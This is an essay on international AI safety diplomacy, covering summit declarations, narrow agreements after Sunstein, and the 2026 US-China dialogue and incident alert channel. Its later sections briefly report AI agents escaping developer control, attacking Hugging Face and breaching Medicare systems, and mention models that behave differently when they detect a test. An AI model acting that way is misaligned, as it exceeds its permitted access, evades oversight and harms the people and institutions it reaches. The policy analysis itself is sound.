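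Long lists cause a different problem, because they let governments choose which promises to act on first. The Paris signatories wanted AI to be "human rights based, human-centric, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy", and set six priorities, including digital access, jobs and the environment. They also favoured open models, but the statement gives no guidance on what a government should do if an open model could help both a poor country's hospitals and an attacker. Adding subjects probably helped to attract more signatures, because each government could find its own concern in the text.

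Governments sometimes see each other's safety measures as censorship or trade barriers. In Paris, the signatories pledged to address AI's risks to information integrity. On the same day, Vance promised that American AI would not become "a tool for authoritarian censorship", as quoted in TheWrap's *JD Vance Says AI Will Never Replace Humans*.

The China-led UN resolution calls for a "non-discriminatory business environment". The phrase concerns companies and countries, not the groups of people that fairness laws protect. China can cite it against American chip controls, which Washington defends as a security measure. The United States was able to co-sponsor the resolution because it isn't binding and doesn't mention chips.

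Tests are also difficult to share when they measure different things. The Seoul ministers acknowledged a mild form of this problem when they called for methods that take account of cultural and linguistic diversity. Better translation would help with that, but not with the conflict between American and Chinese tests. The American government's test of Kimi K2 Thinking treated agreement with Communist Party talking points as a fault, while China's filing test checks for answers that harm the country's image or interests. An answer that contradicted the party could therefore improve a model's American result and damage its Chinese one, and neither result would show whether the model could help someone make a pathogen.

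### Rivalry and money as the explanation

A sceptic might say that governments understand each other and fail to agree because they are competing. China's conduct supports this. It was absent from the Seoul ministers' statement, but four months later its own safety framework listed both dangers the ministers had described, so a different idea of danger is a poor explanation for its absence. The United States signed the declaration at Bletchley Park but refused to sign the one in Paris fifteen months later, after an election had changed its government.

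In New Delhi, Kratsios argued that a focus on "safety and speculative risks" protects established companies and isolates developing countries. In the same speech, he announced programmes to help those countries finance purchases of American chips, models and cloud services. His argument may be right, but his government would profit if others accepted it. In November 2026, the United States, India and eight other countries signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains. Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) linked it to competition with China. India had hosted both the United States and China in February, so a common declaration does not determine which side it takes on chips.

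Rivalry does less to explain why the signatories had produced no common figure for the thresholds by the Paris summit. China had not signed the promise to develop thresholds, and most of the governments that had were American allies or partners. Commercial interest could be part of the reason, since a threshold might have forced companies to hold back profitable models, and the change of government in Washington made agreement harder. The work was also hard because the ministers had agreed on a word without settling how much harm it covered.

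Money also doesn't explain the dispute over whether a model should answer accurately about Tiananmen. Offering one model everywhere would probably be cheaper for a Chinese company, and the dispute would remain even if both countries had all the chips they wanted.

Governments' interests seem to explain most of their decisions to sign or refuse joint declarations, but differences in what they mean by "safety" better explain why signing leads to so little, even among friendly governments.

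### The Manchester Compact

Britain wants to try again in 2027, when it leads the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States, China, India and Russia. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), published on 30 November, Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He proposed a "Manchester Compact" that would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use. In September, Stanciuc had reported in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (2026) that Burnham was presenting Britain as an honest broker.

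The proposal followed a letter dated 29 November from the heads of Britain's AI Security Institute. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) quotes them as saying that there are "no known methods" for making a model consistently act as its developers intend. They also saw no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would work on more capable systems. *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026) adds that Burnham saw evidence that AI assisted a cyberattack on the British ministry that pays pensions and benefits.

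The Compact is much narrower than the Paris statement, which should make it easier to tell whether governments are keeping their promises. It concentrates on accountability and loss of control, and China, Russia and many Western governments have already endorsed human control in principle. Governments could still accept its terms while disagreeing, as they have before, about what they mean. Russia wants each state to decide how people keep control of AI. "Independent" checks could mean checks by a body independent of the company, such as China's regulator, or by one also independent of the government, which would exclude that regulator. Incident reporting would need a definition of an incident, which the Hugging Face attack showed is hard to write.

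The G20 normally decides by consensus, so a single member can block the Compact. If the United States holds to the position it took in New Delhi, it might accept voluntary principles but not outside inspectors. Britain could remove the inspectors to get a US signature, or keep them and publish the text without the United States, whose companies build most of the strongest models.

Britain has also tied its own rules to the outcome. In July 2025 Twycross wrote that the government was "clear in our ambition" to bring forward AI legislation. But the government now intends to seek international agreement before introducing a dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Any G20 member that delays the Compact therefore has some influence over when British companies face new duties at home.

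## Narrow agreements between governments that define safety differently

Governments that sign a summit declaration usually agree on a general word but still disagree about particular cases. In a narrow agreement, they settle one case without resolving the general question. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein named this practice in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995). One of his examples is a law protecting endangered species, which people can vote for whether they value a rare plant for its own sake or think it may one day yield a medicine.

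Sunstein was writing mainly about judges, who have to decide cases together without sharing a philosophy. He also described people who accept an abstraction, such as freedom of speech, but disagree about what it covers. The AI declarations are mostly agreements of this second kind.

*Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) applies the idea to AI. It proposes that scholars concerned with present harms and those concerned with the long term cooperate on selected policies while keeping their own views. These scholars want broadly similar things from AI policy. Governments, however, spy on each other and can gain from breaking a promise, so an agreement between them needs more than tolerance of each other's views.

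### When leaving out the reasons works

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on rules for their warships at sea, including a ban on simulating attacks on the other side's ships and a requirement to signal certain manoeuvres. The two governments had opposite views of what their navies were for, but neither wanted a collision to start a war. Any officer with binoculars could see whether the other ship was keeping the rules.

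In the Yalta agreement of February 1945, the Allies promised Poland "free and unfettered elections" open to "democratic" parties. Stalin's definition of "democratic" excluded most of the parties Churchill and Roosevelt had in mind, and in 1947 the Communists won a rigged election. Stalin may never have intended to keep the promise, but the wording made it easier for him to claim he had kept it.

Two governments that disagree about the reasons for a rule can still make an agreement work if it specifies an act both would recognise and each has its own motive to comply. If they have to return to those reasons to decide what the rule covers, the agreement only postpones the dispute.

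### The US-China talks of 2026

When President Trump visited Beijing in May, he and President Xi Jinping agreed to start a government dialogue on AI. The previous official talks had taken place in Geneva two years earlier, as Xiao (2026) notes in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*. Sandia National Laboratories called the results of those talks modest.

One problem in Geneva was that the two delegations had different expertise. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* reports that the Americans sent technical experts, while the Chinese team included political and foreign-policy officials. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests this was because China saw the talks largely as a way to steady the overall relationship, while the United States saw them as a specialised channel for managing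 risk.

Expectations for the new dialogue were low. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted in the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*, thought the two sides would try to agree on basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model.

On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that each country alert the other to serious AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the Americans kept chip export controls out of the discussion and that Beijing had not yet answered. Bessent told CNBC he wanted a common understanding of the main risks, and mentioned runaway agents and non-state actors, according to Hong Kong Economic Journal's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*. He also blamed OpenAI's management, not its agents, for the attack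 on Hugging Face.

China's commerce ministry confirmed on 24 September that the first dialogue had taken place during that week's trade negotiations (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). The dialogue is part of the trade talks, with He and Bessent in charge. In the ministry's summary of the round (2026), AI is item seven of ten, between financial services and an extension of the tariff truce. This arrangement gives the dialogue senior leaders and regular meetings, but a tariff dispute could interrupt it, and neither official runs a body that tests models or defends networks.

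Xi was in Washington on a state visit that week. The White House announced the dialogue and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents late on the summit's last day, after the summit had seemed to end without a formal AI agreement. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) confirmed both and said the next round would be in November.

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November 2026, this time in Shenzhen. About a week earlier, Bessent had described plans to share testing methods and set up a direct alert channel, as summarised in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Whether officials also held the promised round of the dialogue remains unconfirmed. Neither Reuters' report of Bessent's remarks after the trip nor Xinhua's account of the leaders' meeting mentions one. On 24 November, a caption to an article by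 Gilad Abiri in the Chinese outlet Caixin (2026) still described the next dialogue as scheduled for that month.

The leaders' meeting produced announcements about AI, but the people who were there described them differently. Trump said he and Xi had agreed to make safety rules for AI together, according to the Russian state news agency Sputnik (2026). BigGo Finance reported the agreement under the title *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent was more specific, saying the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

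Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi as saying that the two countries should communicate more to guard against AI's safety risks and should keep AI under human control, but it contains no military pledge. Bessent may have been describing a private understanding or turning a general remark into a specific promise. Until China repeats the military pledge or the two governments publish a text, Bessent's account is weak evidence of what Beijing has accepted.

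### "Super intelligence" or "artificial intelligence"?

The governments also disagree about what to call the subject of their dialogue. The White House said in September that the two sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", or "SI", according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) and CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The Chinese government announced the dialogue without using the term. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are otherwise nearly identical.

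| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name, September | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits related to SI | Risks and benefits related to AI |
| Channel | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |
| Next round | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Shenzhen, November | Joint safety rules (Trump); humans involved in military decisions (Bessent) | More communication on safety risks; AI always under human control |

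Xinhua's Chinese-language reports show a small change in the term they attribute to Trump. In its September report on the White House talks (2026), Trump speaks of *rengong zhineng* (人工智能), the ordinary Chinese term for artificial intelligence. In its November report from Shenzhen (2026), he proposes cooperation on *chaoji zhineng* (超级智能), or super intelligence, while Xi still uses the ordinary term. By then, Chinese editors were willing to attribute the new term to Trump, which falls short of adopting it themselves.

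If "super intelligence" is only Trump's name for AI, the difference is harmless, and the agreement is a good example of Sunstein's idea because each government uses the word it likes for the same dialogue. But researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than any human. In that sense, an "SI incident" has not happened yet, and a government that wanted to stay silent about an attack by today's agents could say that the channel didn't cover it. According to BigGo Finance, Trump said that he and Xi had discussed superintelligence without going into its definition. The two governments could solve the problem by stating in one sentence which systems the channel covers, whatever they call them.

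### What an incident channel has to define

An alert could keep a government from mistaking an accident for an attack. If an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese power company during a test, officials in Beijing would see an attack from the United States and might retaliate. The Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University warns that distrust between major powers could make such incidents look like intentional escalation.

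The published statements leave out most of what the channel would need to work. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that the statements do not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning. Berkowitz adds that nobody has said which incidents would qualify. In a clearer agreement from 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might involve the detonation of a nuclear weapon.

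*Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that the American proposal covered AI incidents that threaten national security. That wording could lead to disputes, because Beijing's idea of national security includes the party's own rule. Beijing could report that an American model was giving Chinese users forbidden answers about the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown, and Washington would refuse to treat this as an incident. A list of specific events would be safer. It might include an agent breaking into another country's networks, a model copying itself beyond its developer's control, and the theft of a model that can help make weapons.

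Governments could base the threshold for an alert on the target, so that an agent that reached a hospital, a power grid or a military network would trigger one even if it had damaged nothing. If every escape during testing led to an alert, officials would soon stop reading them, since California alleges more than 80 escapes at OpenAI alone. If the threshold instead followed California's figures for a catastrophe, the warning would come only after 50 people were dead or injured.

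The best-documented incidents of 2026 show how much depends on these choices. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, an American company, so Washington might have seen no reason to tell Beijing. The Medicare breach affected Australia, which is not part of the channel. Although neither incident clearly threatened China, knowing about them could have warned Chinese officials about how such agents behave.

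A government can warn another only about incidents it knows of, so a hotline between them would be delayed whenever a company was slow to report. The United States has no general federal law requiring AI developers to report a loss of control, and OpenAI took weeks to tell Australia about the Medicare breach. Each government would first need to require companies to report incidents under its own law, with a deadline in hours for attacks still under way.

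An emergency call between governments also helps only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that the two countries need a habit of talking before an emergency. Regular test calls between named technical staff would be an easy way to start that habit.

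A country alerted to a runaway AI agent would want to know which addresses the agent was using and how to block it, but those details could expose weaknesses in the sender's systems. The sender would also want some assurance that its warning would not be treated as a confession. A government could also abuse the channel by blaming a runaway agent for an attack by its own hackers. The agreement would therefore have to let the receiving country ask for evidence, such as activity logs, without obliging it to accept the sender's explanation.

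The governments don't have to settle all of this at once. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told ThePrint that a channel for sharing observations about incidents would be an important start, although she expected limited results. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) proposed that the September meeting work on a way to define urgent safety concerns, which would have been a more useful first result than a new name for AI.

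### What rivals could work on together

Two studies from 2025 looked for subjects on which rival countries could cooperate. They used very different methods.

*Promising Topics for US-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared the risks discussed and the remedies favoured in more than 40 policy and company documents from the two countries, using the original-language texts. It found strong or moderate overlap on several subjects, including algorithmic transparency, system reliability and the importance of consulting many kinds of people and organisations.

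Looking for overlap between governments' documents is a sensible way to choose the agenda for a first meeting, but shared terms can hide disagreements that could later undermine an agreement. A company counts as transparent in China when it explains its algorithm to the regulator, while an American critic might call the same company opaque because the public learns nothing. The two countries are closer on the meaning of reliability, since engineers in both can measure how often a system fails.

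*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) examined whether cooperation in each area of research might advance dangerous capabilities, reveal sensitive information or give a rival an opportunity to do harm. It drew on past cooperation over strategic technologies and on existing research links between the United States and China.

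Verification and shared protocols were found suitable for joint work. Verification means checking a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing power went into training it, without handing over the system itself. Shared protocols include agreed steps for handling a dangerous model or responding to an incident. The case for working together on evaluations, which test what a model can do, is less clear. A rival can use a detailed test of whether a model can break into a power grid to learn which skills to train for and which weaknesses to look for.

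Bessent's plan to share testing methods therefore needs care. The two governments could share general methods, such as how to tell when a model is behaving differently because it has detected a test, without sharing the dangerous test questions. Britain and its partners have already shown that testers can compare methods using harmless or mildly harmful requests.

Scientists have reached agreement more easily than diplomats have. In April 2025, more than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore, and their conference led to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, first published that May. The contributors included Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, who work in North America, and Xue Lan and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University. Researchers from leading American AI companies also took part.

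The Singapore Consensus sorts research into assessing risks, building systems that behave as intended, and controlling systems once they are in use. It also identifies "areas of mutual interest", where competitors gain from sharing what they learn, much as rival aircraft makers share information about accidents. The contributors agreed partly because they left out most of what governments argue about, including who should have access to AI and what it may say. They also took part as individuals, so no government has to fund the research or act on its results.

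### Three candidate rules

A narrow agreement has to work even when the officials applying it still disagree about why it exists. Three possible rules differ greatly in how well they would meet this requirement.

| | No AI help with biological weapons | Human control of nuclear launch | No "harmful content" |
|---|---|---|---|
| American motive | Stop terrorists and hostile states | Prevent a launch by mistake | Varies with the party in power |
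| Chinese motive | Protect public safety and order | Keep command with the leadership | Includes protecting party rule |
| Would both condemn the same act? | Usually | In clear cases | Often not |
| Can each check the other? | Partly, for released models | Hardly at all | Yes, but they would disagree about the result |
| Temptation to cheat | Low for public models, higher for secret programmes | Low, except under fear of a surprise attack | High, because each side can redefine the term |

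**No AI help with biological weapons.** Both countries belong to the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, and a pathogen released by a small group could kill people in either. The Center for International Security and Strategy argues that neither country would gain if individuals could do what once required a state laboratory. Anthropic's chief executive suggested a ban of this kind to the Security Council in September.

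The hardest cases concern research with both peaceful and military uses, since a virologist developing a vaccine may ask some of the same questions as an attacker. Officials could still agree on a list of especially dangerous research steps without agreeing on a philosophy of safety. Each country can also test the other's public models with such questions, so American testers will know if a Chinese model with published weights fails.

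A rule for public models would not prevent secret state weapons programmes. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union built an enormous biological weapons programme after signing it. The rule would still reduce the danger from criminals and terrorists, whom both governments have good reason to fear.

**Human control of nuclear launch.** Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. At the Geneva talks that May, China had rejected limits on AI in its nuclear forces, according to a US official quoted by The Washington Times (2024). Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* says the joint statement took more than a year to negotiate, and notes that a separate understanding with Washington risked opening a gap between China and Russia.

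No inspector can look inside either country's command system to check whether the promise is being kept. Both countries may keep it anyway, because a leader who hands the launch decision to software gives up the most important power of the office. The promise would be hardest to keep if one side feared that a surprise attack could kill its leaders before they gave an order. The Soviet Union built Perimeter, also known as "Dead Hand", to make retaliation possible in that situation.

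The wording also allows a human to be formally in control while a machine supplies nearly all the judgement, as when a president has ten minutes to decide and sees only an AI's assessment that missiles are coming. The Shenzhen understanding, as Bessent described it, leaves even more room for this. He spoke at one point of "any military decisions" and at another of "major" military actions, and he asked only that a human be "involved", which is true even of a drone operator who approves 50 machine-selected targets in an hour. The narrower rule about nuclear launch is more likely to last, because everyone can tell what a nuclear launch is.

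A narrow agreement should avoid the term "harmful content" because the two governments define it differently. If they promised to stop AI models from producing harmful content and then had to apply that promise to an accurate answer about Tiananmen, each would accuse the other of breaking the agreement while correctly applying its own rule.

This failure comes from how officials have to apply the rules. An official can recognise instructions for spreading anthrax without asking why the rule exists, but can't decide whether a political answer is "harmful" without asking whom the rule protects. The two governments disagree about that, so the agreement would have left out what officials needed to apply it. People often blame the failure on speech being more sensitive than weapons, but this is a poor explanation because nuclear weapons are also a difficult subject.

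A rule that names the specific content it covers could succeed. Both countries prohibit sexual images of children, for instance, so they could adopt a joint rule on AI-generated ones without agreeing about free speech. The UN Convention against Cybercrime, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024, takes this approach in its articles on child abuse material and on intimate images shared without consent.

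### Cheap promises

None of the commitments announced in September or November clearly obliges a company to do anything. The two leaders gave up little by making them, and both could present them at home as a success. Their countries kept competing. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres. After the meeting, Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

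Bessent answered that competition has nothing to do with a promise to keep humans involved in major military operations. He has a point, since the warship rules of 1972 survived a much more hostile rivalry. But those rules restricted captains every day, forbidding manoeuvres they might have liked to try. A comparable sign of seriousness on AI would be a law requiring developers to report escapes within hours, or a published list of the officials who answer the alert line. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they could produce a joint text or again give separate accounts.

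### Weak verification

The agreements governments can reach most easily can be the hardest to verify. Satellites can count missile silos, but they can't show what a model in a data centre has learned or whether its developer has switched off the safeguards for a test. Verification research might eventually help, which is one reason Bucknall and colleagues rate it highly, but the tools are unfinished and governments can't yet rely on them.

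Defenders of narrow agreements reply that the parties mostly need to keep promises that already suit them. This reply works well for biological terrorism but poorly for a slowdown in frontier development, where each side would gain from cheating if the other complied. A series of small agreements may build trust and contacts, but it won't lead to a treaty on the most powerful models unless someone works out how to check those models.

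### Who is left out

Governments choose the subjects of narrow agreements by looking for dangers that both sides fear. Neither government feels threatened when biased software rejects an applicant. Only China's government sees a Uyghur who wants to know what information a chatbot withholds as a risk, and it wants to control that risk. Fairness scholars can reasonably object that this method favours catastrophic risk whether or not it deserves priority, because catastrophes threaten governments as well as citizens. Sunstein himself accepted that an agreement that avoids deep questions can leave an injustice in place.

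A pact on pathogens doesn't stop anyone from pursuing fairness elsewhere, but officials may be reluctant to criticise a partner whose cooperation they need.

Cooperation can also do direct harm. Xi told Trump in September that the two countries should jointly prevent the misuse of AI, and Bessent wanted to discuss "non-state actors". An American official would take that phrase to mean terrorists and criminal hackers, but a Chinese official might also include an exile group that uses AI to translate banned articles. The UN cybercrime convention has drawn a similar objection, because it provides for sharing electronic evidence about any crime with a maximum sentence of at least four years, and some governments punish dissent that severely. Extradition treaties have long dealt with this problem by letting a country refuse to hand over people wanted for political offences. An agreement on AI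 incidents could include the same right of refusal, so that governments that agree to help each other against hackers would not have to identify each other's critics.
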